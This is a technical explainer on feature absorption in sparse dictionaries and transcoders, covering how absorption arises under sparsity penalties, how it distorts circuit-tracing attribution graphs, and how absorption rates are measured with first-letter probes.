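# Feature absorption in transcoders and how it distorts attribution graphs

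## Transcoders, attribution graphs and the problem of absorbed features

Feature absorption is a fault in sparse dictionaries, the auxiliary networks that researchers train to describe a language model's internal activity in readable units. A unit that appears to mark a general concept, such as "this word starts with S", fails to activate on some of the words it should cover because a unit for a narrower concept has taken over its contribution. The fault matters especially in circuit tracing, the work of finding the chain of internal steps that lead a model to a particular output. One of the main tools for this is the attribution graph. Most of its nodes are units of a sparse dictionary, usually a transcoder, so a unit that wrongly fails to activate has no node in the graph.

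### The model and its neurons

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token, which every layer updates. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the update at layer $l$ and token $t$ in two steps:

$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

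$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

In the first step, the attention heads bring in information from the current token and earlier ones. In the second, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer transforms the result at that token alone. Both steps only add to the vector, so at any depth it is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

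Most neurons in the MLP layers are polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated concepts, so they are poor units for describing a computation. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) add in *circuit-tracer* that neurons are often non-zero, which makes it hard to tell when one is actively firing. However, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder units are themselves "neurons in disguise".

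*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, criticizes researchers for using the word "feature" inconsistently. This matters especially for absorption, which is a mismatch between two things that are both called features. Strictly, a feature is a concept that the language model itself represents or computes with. A latent is one unit of a trained dictionary, and it may or may not match a feature. In *Circuit Tracing*, the Anthropic paper that set out attribution graphs in their current form, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) call the dictionary's units "features" because they think the word better captures the computational role. The "features" in their graphs are therefore latents in the sense defined here.

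### Autoencoders, transcoders and cross-layer transcoders

A sparse dictionary takes activations $h$ from one place in the model and approximates activations $h'$ at a target place:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h}' = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder vector of latent $i$. Its dot product with $h$, plus a bias, gives the latent's preactivation, which the function $f$ turns into a non-negative activation $z_i$. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder vector, which the latent adds to the output in proportion to $z_i$. Absorption is possible because training can adjust the encoder, which determines when a latent fires, separately from the decoder, which determines what the latent contributes. The vector $z$ is much longer than $h$, often by a factor of 32 or more, but only a few of its entries are non-zero on any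 token. The average number of non-zero entries per token is called the L0, and a lower L0 means a sparser dictionary.

In a sparse autoencoder (SAE) the target is the input: the dictionary learns to reconstruct the same activations that it reads. A transcoder reads the input $x$ of an MLP layer and predicts that layer's output. Dunefsky and colleagues trained theirs on the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z(x) \rVert_1$$

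where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's prediction. The first term punishes inaccuracy and the second puts a price on activity.

This change of target makes transcoders well suited to circuit analysis. With SAEs before and after an MLP layer, an analyst knows roughly what went in and what came out, but must go through every neuron in between to connect the two, and the connection holds only for that input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a latent for Polish surnames. An experiment on one prompt might show that it drives a later latent without showing whether English surnames would do the same. A transcoder replaces the nonlinear layer itself, so the direct connection between latents in two different layers becomes a fixed number that an analyst can compute from the weights.

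Transcoder latents seem to be no less interpretable than SAE latents. In a blind rating of 50 random latents of each kind from Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of the transcoder's latents interpretable and 38 of the SAE's. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, used automated scoring and found transcoder latents clearly more interpretable.

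An ordinary transcoder, also called a per-layer transcoder, covers one MLP layer. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) covers all of them together: each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and $y^{\ell}$ for the MLP output there, Ameisen and colleagues compute the activations $a^{\ell}$ and the reconstruction $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ as

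$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU is a function that returns zero below a learned threshold and leaves larger values alone. Training minimises the sum of a reconstruction loss and a sparsity penalty:

$$L_{\text{MSE}} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2, \qquad L_{\text{sparsity}} = \lambda \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tanh\left(c \cdot \lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert \cdot a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

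Here $N$ is the number of latents per layer, $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants that the researchers choose, and $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ is the concatenation of all the decoder vectors of latent $i$. The tanh function rises from zero and levels off at one, so the penalty approximates a count of the active latents, and once a latent is firing strongly, making it fire harder adds almost nothing to the penalty. Without the decoder norm, training could reduce the penalty while keeping the same output by shrinking every activation and enlarging the decoder vectors to compensate.

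The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, an L0 of 88 and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Their CLT for the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, an L0 of 235 and an error of 21.7%. Academic groups can now train CLTs too. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports training one on the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 in 17 hours on eight processors. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) drops the sparsity penalty and allows each token 360 active latents, distributed wherever they help most across the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B. The resulting CLT leaves about 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. Per-layer transcoders are easier to train and are still used. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), for instance, uses transcoders with 163,840 latents each.

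### How an analyst builds an attribution graph

Replacing every MLP layer with its reconstruction produces the replacement model. It only roughly matches the original when run on its own, because errors at one layer feed into the next. With the best CLT for the 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original's on only half of a set of test prompts, though Ameisen and colleagues had chosen prompts that the original got right without being very confident.

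Analysts therefore build a local replacement model for one prompt at a time. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between the true MLP output and the reconstruction at every layer and token, and add that difference back as a constant error term. They also freeze the attention patterns, which set how much each token draws on the others, and the normalisation denominators, which rescale the residual stream, at their values from that run. All of the local replacement model's activations and outputs then match the original's exactly.

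That agreement holds by construction, so it is not evidence that the two models reach their outputs by the same steps. Ameisen and colleagues call using the same steps mechanistic faithfulness, and they tested for it by perturbing both models in the same way. The effects were reasonably similar one layer after the perturbation, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but diverged considerably over more layers.

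With attention and normalisation frozen, the only nonlinearity left is the one inside each latent, and the computation on the prompt becomes a graph with four types of node:

- Latent nodes, one for each latent that is active at a given token position.
- Embedding nodes, one for each token of the prompt.
- Error nodes, which carry the error terms. They have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph offers no account of where their content came from.
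- Output nodes, for the most likely next tokens.

The edge from a latent $s$ to a later latent $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

that is, the activation of the source times the weight of the connection. Where the signal travels straight along the residual stream, $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight: the dot product of the source's decoder vector with the target's encoder vector. For a CLT, one first adds up the decoder vectors through which the source writes before the target's layer. Virtual weights do not depend on the prompt. Attention heads carry further contributions, including all those from earlier tokens, and these do depend on the prompt, through the frozen attention patterns. Edges from embedding and error nodes follow the same logic, with the embedding or error vector in place of an activated decoder.

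Because everything between the latents is linear, the incoming edges of a latent add up to its preactivation (plus its bias, if the dictionary has biases):

$$h_t = \sum_{s} A_{s \to t}$$

If a latent's only incoming edges are 3.0, 1.5 and −0.5, its preactivation is 4.0, and the analyst can see how much each source contributed. When a source latent's activation $a_s$ is 0, all its outgoing edges are zero and it drops out of the graph, whether its concept was absent from the prompt or another latent had absorbed it.

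A raw graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so pruning comes next. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and rescale them so that the inputs to each node sum to one. Calling the resulting matrix $A$, they sum influence over paths of every length:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

They use $B$ to find each node's total influence on the output nodes, weighted by the probabilities of the outputs. They keep the top nodes that together hold about 80% of that influence, then prune the edges in a similar way. This typically removes nine nodes in ten. In one graph, for a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes and a looser one left 236. The completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes does not come from error, was 0.70 for the smaller graph and 0.87 for the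 larger. Others use similar settings. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), for example, limits each graph to the 4,096 most influential latent nodes, then prunes to 80% of node influence and 95% of edge influence.

The remaining graph is small enough to label. Analysts name each latent after looking at the texts on which it fires most strongly, and they often merge nodes that play the same role on the prompt into a supernode, which they treat as one node. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe a typical result in a review by researchers from five organisations. On the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the graph for Gemma 2 2B leads from latents for Texas to latents that promote the answer "Austin", and also has shortcuts that run directly from Dallas to Austin.

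Some attribution graphs are visibly incomplete. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, nearly every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and they could not trace the refusal back to its source. Because attention is frozen, the graph also shows what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. The Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online research journal, has since published a method for including attention. Absorption is harder to spot because the error terms can be small and the graph can look complete.

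### Absorption and harmless splitting

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues named feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (September 2024), a study of SAEs. Their standard example has a general feature, "starts with S", and a specific one, the word "short", which never occurs without the general one. If the SAE's latents matched the model's features, two would fire on the word "short". The SAE can instead add the "starts with S" direction to the decoder vector of the "short" latent and leave the general latent off for that word. This gives an equally good reconstruction with one fewer active latent, so a sparsity penalty favours it, as Chanin and colleagues prove for a simple case.

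The "short" latent is then an absorbing latent. The general latent looks like a detector for initial S but has a gap, a set of inputs beginning with S on which it does not fire. The "short" latent is misleading too, because it looks like a detector for a single word but also passes spelling information to later layers. Chanin and colleagues confirmed with an ablation experiment that the model was relying on this spelling information. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds released by other groups.

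Feature splitting also leaves a dictionary with narrower latents than one might expect, but it does much less harm. In an SAE for the first layer of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found no single latent for initial L; one latent fired on lower-case "l" and another on capital "L". An analyst who notices this can use the two together and lose nothing. For the letter S, the possibilities look like this (leaving out any latents for the words "sun" and "Sam" themselves):

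| Token | Latents that fire if the dictionary mirrors the features | After splitting | After absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | "starts with S" | "starts with lower-case s" | "starts with S" |
| "Sam" | "starts with S" | "starts with capital S" | "starts with S" |
| "short" | "starts with S", "short" | "starts with lower-case s", "short" | "short" |

*Looking for feature absorption automatically*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that people could guess in advance that a feature might split by case. Nobody would guess that the exception is "short". The post gives the hypothetical example of a latent that detects deceptive behaviour except on Mondays. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, describes a hypothetical latent that fires on 95% of the tokens starting with S and misses an arbitrary 5%. Inspecting the texts on which such a latent fires would not reveal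 the problem, because they all contain a word starting with S.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al., March 2025), published by Anthropic six months after Chanin and colleagues' paper, lists absorption among the limitations of its attribution graphs. It gives the example of a latent for "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles", but reports no measurement of how common such latents are. If a dictionary contained this latent, the graph for a prompt about Chicago would include a node for American cities that would be missing from the graph for the same prompt about New York. An analyst comparing the two graphs could easily conclude that the model processes New York differently, even though the only difference is in the dictionary.

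The same paper does have CLT data on splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent active on all twelve. They found none, and latents became more specialised as the CLT grew.

### The evidence for transcoders and the order of work

Most of the direct evidence on absorption comes from SAEs. There is good reason to expect it in transcoders too, because they have the same encoder-decoder structure and train under the same pressure for sparsity. How much to expect is less certain, because a transcoder only has to reproduce what an MLP layer writes. If the layer writes nothing about a word's first letter, the transcoder has no first-letter contribution to absorb.

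Paulo and colleagues measured absorption in SAEs and transcoders using the first-letter test from SAEBench. Their introduction lists absorption among the areas where transcoders improve on SAEs, but their results section describes the two as behaving similarly and the measurements as noisy, and concludes that transcoders can show absorption just as much. This supports the view that transcoders are not immune, but the evidence is too weak to say how much absorption to expect in any particular transcoder, let alone in a CLT, whose latents write to many layers at once.

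An analyst therefore cannot look up how far to trust a given dictionary, and has to deal with absorption at each stage of the work. The analyst first measures absorption in the transcoders available for the model, then uses the results to choose one or train a new one. After building the graph, the analyst labels and groups its nodes, allowing for gaps in when latents activate, and then looks for dependencies that the graph omits because the latent that should have carried them did not activate. With a CLT, the analyst also checks whether a latent that writes to many layers has skipped a step that the original model takes.

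The last task is to decide whether a gap comes from the transcoder or from the model, and even experienced groups have been left unsure. Lindsey and colleagues report that models appear to find a rhyme for "bent" by using latents for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es", together with some dedicated to "-ent". The model may really combine several rough heuristics, or the transcoder may equally have broken up a single rhyme feature. The graphs alone are not enough to tell which.

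## Why sparse training rewards absorption

Absorption lets a dictionary produce the same output with fewer active latents. Chanin and colleagues prove that a sparsity penalty rewards absorption in a simple SAE, and with small changes the proof also applies to transcoders.

### The proof for sparse autoencoders

The proof concerns a general feature with direction $f_1$ and a specific feature with direction $f_2$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are orthogonal unit vectors. An activation $h$ is the sum of the directions of the features present. The features occur together with probability $p_{11}$, the general feature occurs alone with probability $p_{10}$, and the specific feature never occurs alone. The SAE has one latent for each feature, no biases, and a ReLU activation function, which turns negative values into zero.

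Chanin and colleagues compare a family of such SAEs that differ only in the degree of absorption $\delta$, which runs from 0 to 1:

| | Encoder vector | Decoder vector |
|---|---|---|
| General latent | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Specific latent | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

At $\delta = 0$ each latent matches its feature. As $\delta$ grows, the specific feature suppresses the general latent more, and the specific latent's decoder includes more of the general feature's direction.

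When only the general feature is present, $h = f_1$. The general latent has activation 1, the specific latent has activation 0, and the output is $f_1$, as it should be. When both are present, the activations are

$$z_1 = \text{ReLU}\big((f_1 - \delta f_2)\cdot(f_1 + f_2)\big) = 1 - \delta, \qquad z_2 = f_2 \cdot (f_1 + f_2) = 1$$

and the output is

$$(1-\delta)\,f_1 + (f_2 + \delta f_1) = f_1 + f_2$$

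Whatever the general latent no longer supplies comes from the specific latent, so the reconstruction is exact for every $\delta$. Only the sparsity cost changes. Under an L1 penalty, which adds up the activations, the cost is $2 - \delta$ when both features are present and 1 when the general feature is alone. The average is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sp}} = p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}, \qquad \frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{sp}}}{d\delta} = -p_{11}$$

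The slope is already negative at $\delta = 0$, so gradient descent cannot stop at the dictionary that matches the features. But the proof compares only dictionaries in this family, so it does not show that full absorption is optimal among all possible dictionaries.

Absorption cannot happen in reverse. If the general latent included part of the specific feature's direction, it would add that part on every input that has only the general feature, making the reconstruction wrong.

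### What happens in trained SAEs

Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs with four latents on synthetic data with four orthogonal features. The general feature fired with probability 0.25 and the other three with probability 0.05 each. When all four fired independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. The researchers then made one of the rarer features fire only when the general one did, while keeping its overall rate at 0.05. The SAE learned full absorption for that pair, and its latents for the other two features stayed correct. Only the hierarchy had changed, which suggests that it caused the absorption.

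In the formula, these rates give $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$. The sparsity penalty is $0.05 \times 2 + 0.20 = 0.30$ without absorption and $0.05 \times 1 + 0.20 = 0.25$ with it. Absorption lowers the penalty by the rate of the specific feature. This reduction is very small for a single rare word, but the reductions add up over all the words that have their own latents.

Real features vary in strength, which can leave absorption incomplete. In a variant of the experiment, the general feature's magnitude varied around 1. With both features at magnitude 1, the general latent fired at 0.22, compared with 1.00 when its feature occurred alone. With the general feature at 0.90, it fired at 0.12, and at 0.75 it did not fire. These figures imply that the specific latent supplied about 0.78 of the general direction each time and the general latent supplied any remainder. Chanin and colleagues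 call this partial absorption. In a dictionary with JumpReLU, a threshold above 0.22 would eliminate this weak firing.

The "short" latent in the SAE for Gemma 2 2B fits the same description. Its decoder vector has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction that a linear classifier uses to detect an initial S, about a fifth of the main "starts with S" latent's similarity. But on the word "short", it fires about five times as strongly as the main latent normally does, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction.

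### The same argument for a transcoder

What follows is a derivation, not an experimental result. Suppose that the general feature adds $u_1$ to an MLP layer's input and the specific feature adds $u_2$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are orthogonal and have length one. The layer writes $v_1$ when the general feature is present alone and $v_1 + v_2$ when both are present. Give the transcoder these weights:

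| | Encoder vector | Decoder vector |
|---|---|---|
| General latent | $u_1 - \delta u_2$ | $v_1$ |
| Specific latent | $u_2$ | $v_2 + \delta v_1$ |

The activations are the same as before. When both features are present, the output is $(1-\delta)v_1 + (v_2 + \delta v_1) = v_1 + v_2$, which is exact for every $\delta$. The L1 penalty is again $p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$. The SAE is the special case in which the inputs and outputs are the same vectors.

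Only the inputs have to be orthogonal, because the encoders must distinguish the features. The outputs can have any length and any angle between them. The two features can also interact in the MLP layer. Since the specific feature never occurs without the general one, $v_2$ can stand for everything the layer adds when the specific feature is also present, including the effect of any interaction.

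If the layer itself stops writing $v_1$ when the specific feature is present, then $v_2$ contains $-v_1$, and a general latent with a gap describes the layer correctly. The transcoder's weights alone are not enough to tell whether a gap reflects the layer's behavior or absorption.

### Whether other penalties remove the incentive

The bare L1 penalty exaggerates the gain. Absorption makes the specific latent's decoder vector longer, and a penalty on activations alone ignores this. Some training schemes therefore multiply each activation by the length of its decoder vector, or fix every decoder vector at length one, which amounts to the same thing here. The cost with both features present becomes

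$$C(\delta) = (1-\delta)\,\lVert v_1 \rVert + \lVert v_2 + \delta v_1 \rVert$$

If the outputs are orthogonal and have length one, this is $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls steadily from 2 to $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. With the toy model's probabilities, the average penalty falls from 0.30 to about 0.271, so the weighting removes well under half of the incentive. In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive an expression of the same form for SAEs. They trace the problem to penalties that apply to one token at a time, because the loss then doesn't reward a latent for representing a concept consistently across tokens.

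When $v_1$ and $v_2$ point in the same direction, the length of their sum equals the sum of their lengths, so $C(\delta)$ is the same for every $\delta$ and absorption does not reduce a plain norm-weighted L1 penalty. At any other angle, their sum is shorter and absorption lowers the penalty. At 60 degrees, for example, full absorption lowers it from 2 to about 1.73.

How much absorption reduces the sparsity penalty also depends on the relative lengths of the outputs. The cosine similarity of 0.12 for the "short" latent suggests that the general contribution is about an eighth as large as the rest of what the latent writes. With orthogonal outputs of length 0.125 and 1, the penalty is 1.125 for separate latents and about 1.008 for a single absorbing latent. Absorption therefore removes about 94% of the penalty the general latent would have added, so the weighting does almost nothing to discourage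 absorption in this more realistic case.

The tanh penalty in *Circuit Tracing* does not have the exception for parallel outputs. Because the tanh flattens out, one large activation always costs less than two smaller ones with the same total. The table gives the cost with both features present, for outputs of length one and with the constant $c$ inside the tanh set to 1:

| Penalty | No absorption | Full absorption, orthogonal outputs | Full absorption, parallel outputs |
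|---|---|---|---|
| L1 on activations alone | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| L1 weighted by decoder length | 2 | 1.41 | 2 |
| tanh of the weighted activation | 1.52 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| Number of active latents | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The tanh also makes the incentive weak at first for latents that already fire strongly. The penalty is nearly flat at $\delta = 0$ and falls mostly as the general latent approaches zero.

A TopK dictionary enforces sparsity without a penalty term, by keeping the $k$ latents with the highest preactivations on each token and setting the rest to zero. Full absorption frees one of these $k$ slots for another latent, which can reduce the reconstruction error. Under partial absorption, the general latent still fires and uses its slot, but the output loses less if other latents take that slot on some token. The missing part is then $(1-\delta)v_1$, which shrinks as $\delta$ grows.

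Chanin and colleagues confirmed that absorption occurs without an L1 penalty by training a BatchTopK SAE, which limits the average number of active latents per input across a batch. They set this limit to two and used synthetic data with twelve features, including one hierarchical pair. At the firing rates they chose, inputs contained 2.14 features on average, slightly more than the limit. Full absorption reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.90, which is below the limit.

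Even without absorption, a latent in a TopK transcoder can have a positive preactivation and still not fire, because too many other latents rank above it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this rank interference in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. A gap in a latent's firing is therefore not enough to show that another latent has absorbed the general feature.

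### Cross-layer transcoders

The CLT penalty of Ameisen and colleagues uses the length of all of a latent's decoder vectors joined end to end. Write $V_1$ and $V_2$ for the joined outputs of the general and the specific feature. The angle between them depends on

$$V_1 \cdot V_2 = \sum_{\ell} v_1^{\ell} \cdot v_2^{\ell}$$

where $v_1^{\ell}$ and $v_2^{\ell}$ are the parts that go to layer $\ell$. Suppose the general feature's contribution goes only to layer 10 and the specific feature's only to layer 12. Every term in the sum is then zero. The joined vectors are orthogonal even if both contributions point in the same direction in the residual stream, so the norm-weighted cost falls from 2 to 1.41, as it does for orthogonal outputs at a single layer. For the gain to vanish, the two outputs would have to point the same way at every layer and be divided among the layers in the same proportions.

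This incentive depends on joining the vectors before measuring their length. If the penalty instead summed the lengths layer by layer, an absorbing latent that wrote one unit to layer 10 and one to layer 12 would receive a penalty of 2, the same as two separate latents. However, applying a tanh to that sum would restore the incentive.

In Zhuo and colleagues' TopK CLT, all layers share one budget of active latents, so absorption at one layer can free a slot for another.

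A CLT also allows absorption between latents that read at different layers. A specific latent writes only to its own layer and later ones, so it can take over the general latent's contribution only at those layers. The general latent's encoder must also be able to detect the specific feature at the layer it reads from. Specific latents that read early can write to the most layers, which can also let them replace whole steps that the original model computes later. These incentives alone are not enough to estimate how often absorption occurs in a trained CLT.

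### When the assumptions fail

The proof assumes a strict hierarchy. If the specific feature sometimes occurs alone, with probability $p_{01}$, the absorbing latent then adds an unwanted $\delta v_1$ to the output. With $v_1$ of length one, the squared error is $\delta^2$. Within the family of weights above and under a bare L1 penalty with coefficient $\lambda$, the part of the loss that depends on $\delta$ is $p_{01}\delta^2 - \lambda p_{11}\delta$, which is lowest at

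$$\delta^* = \frac{\lambda\, p_{11}}{2\, p_{01}}$$

or at 1 if this is larger than 1. Exceptions to the hierarchy should therefore limit absorption without eliminating it, and a stronger penalty should increase it.

Chanin and colleagues tested a specific feature that occurred with the general one 95% of the time. When both features were present, the general latent fired at 0.67, so the specific latent had absorbed about a third of the general latent's contribution. When the specific feature occurred alone, its latent wrongly added about 0.3 of the general direction. This is far more absorption than the formula predicts, since $\delta^*$ would be almost zero with the main toy experiment's coefficient of 0.00003. Either this run used a stronger penalty or training stopped before reaching the optimum.

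The proof also assumes that only one latent absorbs a given general feature on each token. If two specific features occur together and each latent has fully absorbed the general contribution, the output contains $v_1$ twice. The general latent cannot correct this, because its activation cannot go below zero. The reconstruction stays exact only if the specific latents' degrees of absorption on a token sum to at most 1. First letters meet this condition easily, since a token is only one word, but topics are less likely to, because a passage can be about algebra and geometry at once. A general "mathematics" latent should therefore be absorbed less by its specific latents than a "starts with S" latent is, though this prediction comes from the derivation alone.

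Absorption also requires enough latents. If a dictionary is too small to have a latent for "short", it has no specific latent that can take over the general latent's contribution on that word. Consistent with this, Chanin and colleagues found that wider SAEs absorb more. They also found more absorption in sparser SAEs.

With a strong enough penalty, the general latent may instead replace the specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, analyse a family of concepts such as fruit, of which $k$ members (apple, banana and so on) are present at once. Each member has a part of size $\alpha$ that distinguishes it from the others. Using only a general "fruit" latent saves the cost of $k - 1$ latents but loses the distinguishing parts, which adds an error of $\alpha^2 k$. If each active latent costs $\lambda$, the single latent is the cheaper option when

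$$\lambda \geq \lambda_c = \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For two members with $\alpha = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.5. With only one member present, no penalty is high enough, because a single specific latent incurs the same penalty as the general one and produces no error. Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, although it removes the specific latents and leaves no gap in the general one. They acknowledge that it differs from what Chanin and colleagues measured. The threshold does not predict when a "starts with S" latent will fail to activate on a word.

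### An explanation without a sparsity penalty

*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of absorption that does not depend on penalizing active features. The loss in its theorems is the reconstruction error alone, and sparsity comes from the activation function. The theorems apply to SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders (dictionaries that read and reconstruct several layers or models together), because in this framework the three differ only in which activations they read and predict.

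The theorem on hierarchical concepts deals with a general concept that is present exactly when one of its sub-concepts is, as "dog" is present whenever some breed of dog is. If an encoder has a latent that fires on every breed, then another encoder exists in which one breed activates its own latent instead of the "dog" latent. The proof constructs this second encoder by scaling down the "dog" latent's encoder vector relative to its firing threshold until the breed that activates it most weakly no longer does. It then adds a latent that points in that breed's direction to represent it.

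The theorem proves that a dictionary can have such a gap, but not that training favors one. Tang and colleagues rely on a separate theorem for that. It concerns partial minima, points where changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot reduce the error as long as the same features activate the same latents. Such points exist for achievable activation patterns in which the features are divided among the latents and at least one latent responds to several. The error there is above zero, so a better dictionary exists, but gradient descent may get stuck before reaching it.

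A more effective optimiser should therefore produce more absorption if absorption lowers the loss, but less if absorption occurs because training gets stuck.

The two accounts also differ on the absorbing latent. In the sparsity account, the general feature has its own direction, which the specific latent incorporates. In Tang and colleagues' theorem, "dog" is only the set of its breeds, with no separate direction. The theorem explains why the "dog" latent might miss Border Collies, but not why the Border Collie latent would also carry a general "dog" contribution. The "short" latent does carry such a general contribution. After Chanin and colleagues removed the first-letter direction from it, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling.

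The theorems' assumptions also fit hierarchies poorly. Tang and colleagues assume that features are independent and so rare that two seldom occur together, but a specific feature always occurs with its general one. They list the independence assumption as a limitation. Their experiments measure how many known features a dictionary recovers, not absorption. On synthetic data with 1,000 independent features, a TopK SAE recovered 84.9% of them and a transcoder 23.6%, so transcoders may miss the true features for reasons unrelated to hierarchy. As a remedy, they propose feature anchoring, which ties some latents to known directions.

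For SAEs, the evidence favours the sparsity account, which predicts more absorption at lower L0. Chanin and colleagues found this pattern in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. Training may also sometimes get stuck at a suboptimal solution. That could explain why the SAE in the toy model with 95% co-occurrence absorbed about a third of the general contribution, although the penalty seemed too weak to favour this.

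## Measuring absorption in a transcoder

To measure absorption, a researcher needs a concept that can be identified without using the dictionary. Reconstruction error and L0 can't detect absorption, because a dictionary with absorption produces the same output with fewer active latents, which lowers L0 without raising the error. A word's first letter is a convenient concept to test because the spelling gives the right answer. Chanin and colleagues built their test around one case, the word "short" in Gemma 2 2B.

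### The "short" case

The SAE in this case reads the residual stream at layer 3 and has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 looks like a detector for an initial S. Its F1 score is 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision (the share of its firings that fall on S words) with recall (the share of S words on which it fires). In a prompt containing a series of S words, it fired on every one except "short", where latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fired instead. The information was still available, since a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the same activations, recognised "short" as an S word, and the model could spell it.

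Latent 1085 is only weakly aligned with the probe's direction (cosine similarity 0.12), but it fires strongly enough to make up for latent 6510 not firing.

This doesn't yet show that the model uses the contribution. To find out, Chanin and colleagues gave the model a prompt with a few words and their first letters, followed by "short has the first letter:". They inserted the SAE together with its error term, so that the model's output stayed the same, and then set one latent at a time to zero at the "short" token. They measured the effect on

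$$m = g[y] - \frac{1}{|L|-1} \sum_{l \in L,\; l \neq y} g[l]$$

where $g[l]$ is the model's raw score for the letter $l$, $y$ is the correct letter and $L$ is the set of capital letters. Zeroing latent 1085 changed $m$ by more than 6. No other latent had an effect anywhere near that size; all were well below 0.5.

Latent 1085 presumably also carries information about the word's meaning, which could have caused the effect. To test this, Chanin and colleagues projected the probe's direction out of the latent and ablated what was left, and the effect disappeared. The latent's decoder vector has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, so the part they removed accounts for about 1.4% of the vector's squared length, but the model's answer depended on it.

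### From one case to an absorption rate

Chanin and colleagues turned this case into a procedure that covers every letter:

1. Train a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations at the word's token, using 80% of the words. Use the other 20% for evaluation.
2. Find the main latents for the letter by k-sparse probing. This means training a penalised probe on all the latents, keeping the $k$ with the largest weights and training an ordinary probe on those alone. If going from $k$ to $k+1$ raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, the extra latent also counts as a main latent.
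3. Collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents fires. If a letter has more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
4. Estimate the ablation effect of each latent on these words with integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual activation.
5. Count a case of absorption if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next.

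The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words with that letter that the linear probe classifies correctly.

The second step keeps harmless splitting from being counted as absorption. For example, one SAE split the letter L into uppercase and lowercase latents. Adding the second latent raised the F1 score by about 0.08, and each further latent raised it by less than 0.01.

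Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. They expect almost any cosine threshold between 0 and 0.05, and any ablation margin between 0.5 and 3.0, to work equally well. Most of the absorbing latents they found had a cosine similarity of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe.

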